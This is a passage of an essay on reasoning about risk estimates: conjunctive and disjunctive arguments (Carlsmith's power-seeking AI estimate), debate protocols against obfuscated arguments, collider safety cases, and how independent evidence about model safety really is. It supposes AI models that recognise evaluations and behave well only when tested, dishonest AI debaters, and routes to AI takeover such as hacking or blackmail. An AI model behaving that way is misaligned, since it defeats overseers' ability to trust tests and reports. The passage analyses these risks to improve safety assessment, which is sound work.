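People often multiply their unconditional credences in the premises, which gives the right answer only if the premises are independent. For the second row, the result could be far too high or far too low.

### Carlsmith's six premises

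In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used this method to estimate the risk that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His argument is conjunctive, meaning that it works only if every premise is true. Each credence below is conditional on the premises above it.

| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
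| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
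| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The uncertainties of the six premises in Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI add up to 2.15. Under Adams's bound, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties, so a total above 1 would guarantee no minimum probability for the conclusion. Multiplying the premises' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises, gives about 5%, an estimate Carlsmith called "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

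Small changes to six numbers can double their product. Raising the first five credences to 75%, 85%, 50%, 70% and 50%, a change of five or ten points each, would give 10.6% instead of 5%. Few people can tell whether their credence in such a premise is 40% or 50%, so the final figure could easily be out by a factor of two. Carlsmith says his main hope was to set out the argument in a way that helps people debate it, and the breakdown is more useful for that than for producing the 5% estimate.

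The product is also only a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, because catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that nobody thought fit to deploy might get out by accident. Carlsmith later said that he didn't think such routes accounted for close to half of the total risk. If he is right, including them would raise his original estimate of 5% to less than 10%.

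### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people should avoid this kind of estimate altogether. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he criticises an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, for a combined chance of 1 in 64. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance.

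Yudkowsky mainly objects that people don't really condition on the earlier stages. They know they should, but they find it hard to imagine how much their opinions would change if, for example, a candidate they had dismissed kept winning.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 20% chance that Trump is a very effective campaigner, with a 0.9 chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he isn't, with a 0.4 chance of passing each. Before the race, his chance of passing any single stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, as Silver thought. But his chance of passing all six is 0.2 × 0.9^6 + 0.8 × 0.4^6, or about 11%, which is seven times the 1.6% we get by multiplying six chances of 0.5. If he passes the first four stages, he is probably the effective campaigner, and his chance of passing the last two is 72%.

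Yudkowsky also says that people avoid extreme probabilities. If nobody will assign any stage more than 90%, a sceptic can make anything look improbable by adding stages. Finally, people leave out alternative routes to the outcome, so some of the stages they list may not be necessary.

These are good warnings, but they don't show that multiplying is a fallacy. The rule is a theorem, and it gives a wrong answer only when people use the wrong numbers or misread the result. A single surprising election can't show how often that happens. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the fallacy's name could refer either to these mistakes or to any estimate that uses stages. Another passed on a remark from a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, that the top forecasters there used the method all the time.

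Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), describes Yudkowsky's list of mistakes as "a way to screw up predictive modeling". Several commenters couldn't see where Kaufman had made those mistakes, and he had already produced a second version of the estimate without the steps he thought very likely to succeed. But one commenter thought he had probably not conditioned far enough on the success of earlier steps. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, that might be because cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would make most of the later steps more likely too.

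*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages gives systematically low estimates. Its author was 75% confident that its claims were largely correct. This may be true of how people usually apply the method, but a sceptic can exploit the bias to lower an estimate only if the other side lets her choose the stages.

### Soares against Carlsmith

Nate Soares of MIRI applied the objection to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each premise, they will give most premises a probability near 50%, and the final probability will approach 1 in 2^*n* for an argument with *n* premises. That is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had offered versions of both lengths, and his 5% estimate lies between the two figures. Soares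 worried that this estimate came mostly from the argument's format.

If Carlsmith's low estimate were mainly due to the number of premises, his three-premise version should have given a much higher answer than his six-premise one, but he got about 5% from both. This is only weak evidence against such an effect, because he knew the first answer when he worked out the second and may have wanted the two to agree.

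Soares tried the exercise himself. His probabilities for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His probabilities for the six-premise version were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the lower figure as a sign that even he had failed to condition properly, and said his real estimate was higher than either.

Comparing the two six-premise lists shows where Soares and Carlsmith disagree. Soares's overall probability is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and two premises account for a factor of more than five. Soares gives 90% to the premise that alignment is hard, while Carlsmith gives it 40%. Soares gives 95% to the premise that power-seeking will grow until it disempowers everyone, and Carlsmith again gives 40%. Soares thinks few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith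 replied that he had been thinking of revising this second premise to reflect a stronger link between the two. This useful exchange would have been harder to have without the list.

Carlsmith replied that some arguments really are conjunctive, so multiplying probabilities is the right method for them. One example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Applying the method well requires finding the steps an argument actually needs and making any hidden common cause a separate premise. He suggested doing this with Trump's ability as a campaigner, much as the model above does. He also thought that three premises were close to the minimum for the argument about AI risk, since advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

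### One estimate computed both ways

Soares's best point was that Carlsmith had treated catastrophe as the outcome that requires several premises to all be true, when one can just as easily treat survival that way. For example, surviving until 2070 might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that handles it competently. Soares suggested that a person trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. The product is 22.5%, which makes the chance of catastrophe 77.5%, about 15 times Carlsmith's figure. Soares stressed that these were not his own numbers.

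Carlsmith replied that the result depends mostly on the claim that humanity needs all three, which is clearly not certain. For example, a research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy problem.

The estimate can be recomputed without that claim. If the three conditions are independent, there is a 22.5% chance that all of them hold, a 45% chance that exactly one is missing, and a 32.5% chance that two or three are missing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that humanity survives for certain in the first case, half the time in the second, and one time in ten in the third. Its chance of survival is then

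0.225 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.325 × 0.1 ≈ 0.48

and the chance of catastrophe falls from 77.5% to 52%. Carlsmith's estimate needs the same correction. If there is a 5% chance of catastrophe even when one of his premises is false, his total rises from 5% to about 10%.

Each side had left out ways for the other to be right. Adding them brings the two estimates closer together, though they still differ by a factor of five. The remaining gap comes from different opinions about AI, and rearranging the premises can't close it.

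### Too many routes

A disjunctive argument offers several routes to its conclusion, any one of which is enough. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this format has the opposite bias. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes to a disaster, each with a true probability of 1%, for a total of 10%. An assessor who thinks it would be immodest to go below 5% for any route will give each one 5% and get a total of 50%.

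According to the post, people rarely add up the probabilities of the separate routes to a conclusion explicitly. They just call the case for it disjunctive and leave the audience to imagine a large total. The post adds that a disjunctive argument is fine if the probabilities of its routes are accurate.

Routes can also share a premise. Somebody might list ten ways for an AI model to take power, such as hacking, bribery and blackmail, and give each a probability of 0.05. But every route requires the model to try. A person with a credence of 0.1 in the danger claim can't consistently give the routes a combined probability above 0.1, however many there are. To avoid this inconsistency, one can first estimate the probability of the shared premise, then the probability that at least one route would work if the model tried.

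### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The arguments so far have had few enough premises to discuss one by one. Others have hundreds of steps, and people may soon have to judge many more of these as AI systems write them. One proposed way to judge them is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges. The debaters keep breaking the disputed claim into smaller ones until they reach one the human can judge directly.

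In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested the idea in 2020 with people as the debaters, mostly on physics questions about things like icebergs and balls on strings. They fixed several problems with the rules, such as debaters being evasive or exploiting ambiguous words, but they couldn't fix one they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could find.

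They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who wants to say that it is prime can pick some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. His opponent knows that one of these claims must be false, but she can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. If she picks one anyway, he splits its range into two smaller ones and the problem starts again. Almost every range the judge could check really does contain no factor.

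Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the two sides' arguments look so different. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build one, a debater picks a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it's wrong. He asserts it, then supports it with another sub-claim chosen the same way. After many rounds, he has probably assumed several false things, but he doesn't know which, so his manner doesn't reveal them.

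The honest debater can't just ask the judge to distrust long arguments, because hers may be long too. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments as trees, and less than half of each tree contained about 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably too much to ask of the judge. Adams's bound shows why the judge needs such confidence. If 30 essential claims are each 96% certain, their uncertainties add up to 1.2, so the bound guarantees nothing about the conclusion.

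Spot checks don't help much either. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a reviewer who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument they can't check in full only if random checks would expose a flaw. That requires the argument to be either fairly small or robust enough to be wrong only if many steps are. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments.

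### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes new rules that remove the liar's advantage. One AI, Alice, breaks her claim into sub-claims. The other, Bob, only has to say how probable the sub-claims are, rather than find a mistake. Alice then picks one where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She earns a reward only if she has the direction right, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

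Suppose Alice makes ten sub-claims, exactly one is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob can give each sub-claim a probability of 0.9 and still give her conclusion a probability of zero, as in the ten-ticket lottery. To profit from betting against him, Alice would have to identify a sub-claim for which 0.9 is clearly too high or too low, and she can't do that reliably without knowing which one is false.

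Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win under the protocol if she knows the answers to her sub-claims and her argument is stable. They also prove that Bob always has a strategy that wins on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computation than she does, even if her argument is unstable.

An argument is stable with parameter *ρ* if, whenever each sub-claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of changing. If the conclusion needs all *n* sub-claims, *ρ* is *n*. But suppose two-thirds of studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that most do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so *ρ* is only 4. By the same arithmetic, *ρ* is about 21 for Adams and Levine's conclusion that at least 600 people are Democrats.

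The protocol therefore protects people from obfuscated arguments, but it also rejects some good arguments. An honest debater who can offer only a long, fragile argument will lose, and the honest physics arguments of 2020 look much like this kind of argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical sub-claims with a proof checker such as Lean and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

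The result has other limits. The bound on Bob's computation grows so fast with the number of sub-claims in each round that this number has to stay small. With ten sub-claims, the bound includes a factor of about a billion. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it constructs that strategy using the true answers, so in practice training would have to find it. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, while someone deciding whether to release a model wants the right answer to one. A debater that is honest 99.9% of the time could be lying about that question.

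An early preprint of the theorem defined stability using the wrong kind of probability, which made the main result incorrect. Three of the paper's authors later found and fixed the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removes the reliance on averages. In its debates, Alice says which of her sub-claims are true. Bob then either picks a sub-claim to examine or shows that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her and that a majority would be enough. If the majority is actually against her, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so Bob has about a 95% chance of finding a false one by checking ten at random. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support her, a single false claim could change the result, and ten checks would find it only 20% of the time, so Bob would object that the argument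 is too fragile.

The saving can be very large over several rounds. With three rounds of 99 sub-claims, the full argument has about 970,000 final claims. If *ρ* is 4 in each round, a single debate catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. This holds for every individual question, and Bob needs to know only the argument's structure, not which sub-claims are false.

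Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it has access only to people's verdicts and not to how they reach them. For an argument that needs all 99 sub-claims in every round, *ρ* is 99, and debate would save nothing over checking everything. A developer who wants others to be able to check a long safety argument should therefore build it so that it still holds despite some mistakes.

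Both protocols also assume that the human judge's final verdicts are correct. If judges wrongly believe that a clean test record shows how a model will behave when it has a real opportunity, a dishonest debater can win by making that claim.

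## How several arguments can justify more confidence than one

Even a carefully checked argument may contain a mistake that nobody noticed. For a moderate risk, such as 10%, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong barely changes the estimate. But some experts report risks of one in a billion, and the chance that an argument is wrong is almost always higher than that.

### The limit on one argument

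Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this problem. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is correct: its theory and model are good enough for the purpose, and its calculations contain no mistakes. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that", and P(not A) is the probability that the argument fails. A report on a risk gives only P(X|A). It can include a backup for an uncertain step, but it can't allow for every mistake it might contain.

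Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument fails, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of failure adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering the report's estimate to one in a trillion would barely change that total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 that a particle collider would cause a disaster, a figure no single argument can justify.

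The correction works in both directions. If an argument makes catastrophe 99.9999% certain, the chance of a flaw should lower that figure.

### How often arguments fail

The 1 in 1,000 figure is a guess, but Ord and colleagues had some evidence for it. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Most retractions were for honest errors, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

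Simple arithmetic also goes wrong surprisingly often. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on them. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

Correct arithmetic doesn't help if the model leaves something out. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Sometimes the theory itself is incomplete. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating it.

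The mathematician Richard Hamming once agreed to check some arithmetic for a physicist, then learned that it gave the probability of a test bomb igniting the atmosphere. He told the physicist that the arithmetic seemed right but that he didn't know about the formulas. The physicist replied that he only wanted the arithmetic checked.

None of these figures measures how often careful safety analyses fail. Biomedical papers are a poor guide to physics, and many copying errors don't affect a paper's conclusion. But in the example above, the chance that the argument fails would have to be well below one in a million before the reader could ignore it, and nothing in the record suggests that people are that reliable.

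*The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay by Gwern, collects examples of errors in published proofs. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviewed new mathematics, reportedly said that most new results were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. When German mathematicians prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, they found so many errors that Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting them. She repaired all but one paper without major changes to the theorems. Gwern admits that the evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that a proof is much more likely to be wrong than its theorem is to be false.

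### A flawed argument can have a true conclusion

If a safety argument fails, we lose the support it gave and have to fall back on whatever else we know. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong therefore doesn't imply a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. People sometimes treat the two as equal, which sets P(X|not A) to 1, as if a flaw in the argument would cause the disaster.

Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which started running in New York in 2000, would produce "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert the whole Earth into strange matter. One study put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. As *Probing the Improbable* points out, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument.

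The safety argument relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies despite billions of years of similar natural collisions. This was a mistake, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however many others have been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, they got a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion still held despite the error.

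Ord and colleagues also considered whether their method would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answered that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They accepted that their own argument might be flawed as well. But even someone who is 90% sure it is flawed should raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million, because a 10% chance that the risk is one in a million adds one in ten million to the total.

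### Multiplying the odds

Several arguments together can sometimes justify extreme confidence that no single argument could. This is easiest to see with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim.

People can be nearly certain of something without a proof if they have several independent pieces of evidence for it. Suppose someone starts with even odds and finds four such pieces, each of which multiplies the odds by 10. Together they raise the odds to 10,000 to 1, a probability of 0.9999. Any one of them alone would have raised the probability only to 0.91.

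Two witnesses' evidence is independent, in the sense used here, if, once we know what really happened, learning what one said tells us nothing about what the other said. Good witnesses to the same event will still usually agree, because both saw it. Four copies of one witness statement are not independent. After the first copy, the others are certain to match whether or not the witness was right, so each has a ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 10 to 1.

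### Shared causes of failure

Most real evidence falls between these extremes. Suppose favourable evidence is certain if the claim is true. If it is false, each piece still has a 1 in 10 chance of being favourable, but there is also a probability *c* of a shared fault that makes every piece favourable. The probability that *n* pieces all mislead us is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.1^*n*

The second term shrinks quickly as *n* grows, but the first doesn't shrink at all. The combined likelihood ratio can therefore never exceed 1/*c*.

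| Favourable pieces of evidence | Combined ratio with no shared fault | Combined ratio with a 1% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 2 | 100 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| 4 | 10,000 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| 10 | 10 billion to 1 | 100 to 1 |

After the fourth piece, more evidence of the same kind adds almost nothing. Checking for the fault, or finding evidence it couldn't affect, would help much more.

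A second argument adds less confidence if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose two arguments each put a risk at 1 in a billion, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and either is enough to establish the figure if it holds. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in a million. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 when both fail, the total risk is about 2 in a billion. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that ruins both arguments, the total is about 1 in 10 million, and a third argument with the same weakness won't lower it.

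More agreement can even make a claim less credible. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this with examples from archaeology, law and cryptography. Memory is unreliable enough that some witnesses should fail to pick out the culprit in a police line-up. If enough witnesses all choose the same person, it can become more likely that something contaminated the process (*The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, 2022).

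Suppose each witness has a 60% chance of picking the suspect if he is guilty and a 10% chance if he is innocent. There is also a 1% chance that the police have rigged the line-up so that everyone picks him. If three witnesses all pick him, the likelihood ratio for guilt is about 20 to 1. If ten do, it is only 1.6 to 1, because even if he is guilty, all ten would pick him in a fair line-up only about 0.6% of the time. A perfect score on an AI safety test deserves similar suspicion if even a well-behaved model should sometimes fail by accident.

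### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva smashes protons together at very high energies. Before it started in 2008, some people feared that it would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists gave several arguments that it wouldn't, and their history shows how hard it is to tell how many arguments are independent.

*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a critical legal history of the dispute, starts with a 1999 safety report on the New York collider. In the report, physicists calculated that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole and called the idea "a pipe dream". Two years later, other physicists worked out that if space has hidden extra dimensions, the LHC might make one every second. In 2003 a safety panel set up by CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, therefore argued instead that such small black holes would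 evaporate almost instantly by giving off radiation, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. But nobody had observed this radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped persuade physicists that it exists, co-wrote a paper calling its existence in real black holes "an open question". He still thought that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

Another argument for the LHC's safety came from cosmic rays, particles from space that hit the Earth at enormous speeds. CERN's safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), estimates that over 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed, and that each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10^17 collisions in total. The equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes has therefore already taken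 place on Earth without destroying it.

This simple version is flawed because the two kinds of collision leave their products moving at different speeds. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so anything they create keeps flying forward at close to the speed of light. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a black hole could come out slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. An electrically charged black hole from a cosmic ray would still slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, but a neutral one would fly straight through both. The Earth's survival is therefore only weak evidence that neutral black holes trapped by its gravity would be harmless.

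Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, tried to close this gap. They first argued that black holes would decay even if Hawking's original derivation was faulty, because in quantum mechanics an object made from ordinary particles can generally turn back into them. They then assumed that this argument was wrong and examined what a stable, neutral black hole would do.

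The argument has two cases, which depend on the distance at which gravity starts behaving normally, rather than as it would with extra dimensions. If this distance is under about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If it is over about 15 ångströms, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, which are dead stars with about the Sun's mass in a body the size of the Earth. White dwarfs are dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole, yet astronomers have found suitable ones that are more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible distance.

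Neutron stars are denser still, but their magnetic fields reduce the energy of cosmic rays before they land. Giddings and Mangano got around this by considering neutron stars with a companion star. A cosmic ray could hit the companion and make a neutral black hole, which would fly into the neutron star unaffected by its magnetic field. This argument is weaker if most high-energy cosmic rays are heavy nuclei rather than protons.

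### How independent were the collider arguments?

*Probing the Improbable* describes the paper as making three arguments in sequence, each of which matters only if the previous ones fail: black holes decay; if they don't, they can't lose their charge; and if they can lose it, observations of stars show that they are harmless. The arguments about decay and charge are clearly not independent, because Hawking radiation and the usual way for a black hole to lose its charge depend on similar quantum effects.

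This dependence makes disaster less likely. A black hole would be dangerous only if it were both stable and neutral, so the effect that makes black holes decay would have to fail while the effect that removes their charge still worked. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which that happens. If physicists were wrong about both effects, black holes would be stable but would keep their charge, and the Earth and Sun would already have collected many of them without harm. So when two arguments might fail for the same reason, it helps to ask what the world would be like if they did.

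The arguments from the Earth, white dwarfs and neutron stars overlap in a less helpful way, because all three use the same theory of gravity in extra dimensions and similar calculations of how black holes grow. Both star arguments also need estimates of cosmic rays. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected that, under a different model, a black hole might destroy the Earth but not a white dwarf. He also argued that black holes smaller than Giddings and Mangano had assumed might pass through white dwarfs. Giddings and Mangano replied within three weeks that he had used a formula inconsistently, but according to *The Black Hole Case* they never answered the point about size. Two physicists whose model Plaga had used later co-wrote a paper arguing that the model didn't lead to disaster.

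*The Black Hole Case* also stresses that the argument rested on eight white dwarfs. This makes the argument sound more fragile than it is, since Giddings and Mangano listed those stars as examples. A better complaint is that the reviews were not independent of the work they reviewed. Mangano co-wrote both their paper and the CERN review that relied on it. The claims also got stronger at each stage without comparable new evidence. The wording went from "no risk of any significance whatsoever" in the paper to "no conceivable danger" in the review, and a CERN committee then declared that "any possibility" of danger was excluded.

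In 2008, Ord and colleagues found the safety arguments impressive but thought the risk needed more analysis. With 6.5 billion people alive, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 would require a risk of disaster below about 1.5 in ten million. If there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that the whole safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had given a reason to think it was.

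That seems a little harsh, because a disaster required several unlikely things to be true at once even without the star argument. Still, the star argument was an improvement, since it relies on different evidence than Hawking's theory does and outsiders can check it. John Ellis of CERN offered much weaker reassurance when he told colleagues that they would know the review was right within weeks of switching the collider on. By Giddings and Mangano's figures, a stable black hole could take tens of thousands of years to do any visible harm in some scenarios.

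### Two-legged arguments

Engineers often build two different versions of a critical system, so that one still works if the other fails. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, examined whether the same idea works for arguments. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, then analysed a simplified example mathematically.

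In one example, the claim is that a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. One "leg" of the argument is a long series of tests without a failure. This leg is worthless if the oracle, the method for deciding whether each test result is correct, misses failures. The other leg is a proof that the system meets its specification, and it is worthless if the specification is wrong.

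Under one set of assumptions, testing alone or proof alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4%. Under another set, in which mistakes in the oracle and the specification tend to occur together, testing alone leaves a 7.4% doubt, and adding the proof only reduces it to 6.2%.

Whether the two mistakes tend to occur together can matter more than how likely each one is. In one calculation, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the final doubt is 0.022%. If the oracle is always wrong in those cases, the final doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as much.

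Adding a second argument can even lower confidence. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, confidence in the claim starts at 0.80. The proof alone raises it to 0.966, and the tests alone raise it to 0.9996, but both together raise it to only 0.967. This happens because very few systems in the example would pass verification against a correct specification, while every system would pass against a wrong one. Passing therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.03% to about 3.9%. If the specification is wrong, the test oracle probably is too, so the test results are much weaker evidence.

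Favourable evidence can lower confidence even when an argument has only one leg. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 0.996 to 0.668, because such a long clean record makes it more likely that the test oracle is broken. Littlewood and Wright chose unusual numbers to get these results and don't know whether real experts would ever hold such beliefs, but the results still mean that favourable evidence can't be assumed to strengthen an argument.

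### When repetition is better than variety

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that varied evidence isn't always better than more of the same. In a simple version of their model, an instrument either always gives the right answer or answers at random. Two positive readings can come from the same instrument or from two different ones.

Suppose each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and a useless one gives a positive reading 20% of the time. Two positive readings from the same instrument have a likelihood ratio of 7.25 to 1, while one positive reading from each of two instruments gives about 5 to 1. The repeated readings are stronger evidence because a useless instrument would probably have given at least one negative reading, so two positives suggest that this one works. If each instrument has an 80% chance of being reliable,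 readings from two instruments are stronger evidence, with a ratio of 441 to 1 compared with 101 to 1 for a single instrument.

The result holds only if useless instruments give random answers. If an instrument always reads "safe", a second reading adds nothing. The same is largely true when a dangerous model recognises tests and behaves well in all of them. Repeating a test helps if the worry is noise, but the worry about AI is mostly deception or bias, which calls for a different kind of test.

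### Failing to find an alternative

Giddings and Mangano's remark that they knew of no consistent theory with stable, neutral black holes is an example of another kind of argument, the no-alternatives argument. Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger analysed it in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), partly because some physicists defend string theory with it. If scientists have looked hard for alternatives to a theory and found none, they have some evidence that few exist, which makes the theory more likely to be right.

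Dawid and his colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, failing to find alternatives to a theory raises its probability, but the increase can be tiny. Suppose a problem is equally likely to have few possible solutions or many, and the favoured theory has an 80% chance of being right if there are few and 20% if there are many. Its probability starts at 50%. Suppose also that a search for alternatives would fail 90% of the time if there are few solutions. If the problem is so hard that the search would also fail 60% of the time if there are many, a failed search raises the theory's probability only to 56%. If the search would fail only 10% of the time with many solutions, the probability rises to 74%. Even a perfect search couldn't raise it above 80%, which is the theory's chance of being right if there are few solutions.

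The physicist Carlo Rovelli objected that calling this "confirmation" is misleading, because scientists normally use that word for strong evidence and the theorem guarantees only some increase. The philosopher Kyle Stanford had already argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own. The 1999 report on black holes is a small example, since its calculation did not include the extra dimensions that changed the assessment two years later.

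These objections limit the argument without refuting it. A failed search for alternatives is good evidence when the searchers have often found them in similar cases. If auditors usually find the hidden goals that other researchers have deliberately trained into models, then finding none in a new model is some evidence that it has none. That evidence is much weaker if nobody has tested the auditors, or if the new model is much more capable than those they practised on.

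### Which evidence about a model is independent?

A company might offer three kinds of evidence that its model won't try to disempower people when it has a real opportunity. The model behaved well in tests, its written reasoning contained no plans to seize power, and it gave good answers when asked what it would do. Suppose a safe model would pass all three checks, while a dangerous one would have a 1 in 10 chance of passing each. If the checks were independent, passing all three would give a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the model being safe.

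But a model that recognises when people are evaluating it could pass all three tests for that reason. If there is a 30% chance that a dangerous model would do this, the combined likelihood ratio is only about 3.3 to 1. Someone who started with even odds should then have a credence of about 0.77 in the safety claim, and a hundred more tests of the same kind would not change that.

Evidence from inside the model could be more useful. Interpretability researchers study a network's internal computations and might find signs of deception that its behaviour doesn't reveal. If such a check had a ratio of 10 to 1 regardless of the model's behaviour, the credence would rise to 0.97. Reaching the 0.999 needed in the earlier release example would take a ratio of about 300 to 1, which is probably far beyond current tools. The check also wouldn't be completely independent, because researchers develop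 these tools on models they already know to be deceptive, and a model that is good at fooling tests might look different inside.

Other evidence overlaps in less obvious ways:

| Evidence | What could make it fail together with the tests |
|---|---|
| Earlier models from the same company caused no disaster | They may have lacked the ability or the opportunity, as the new model does in tests |
| The model did badly when asked to carry out a dangerous task | It may have recognised the test and deliberately done badly |
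| A second AI model reviewed the transcripts and found nothing | If it came from similar training, it may have the same blind spots |
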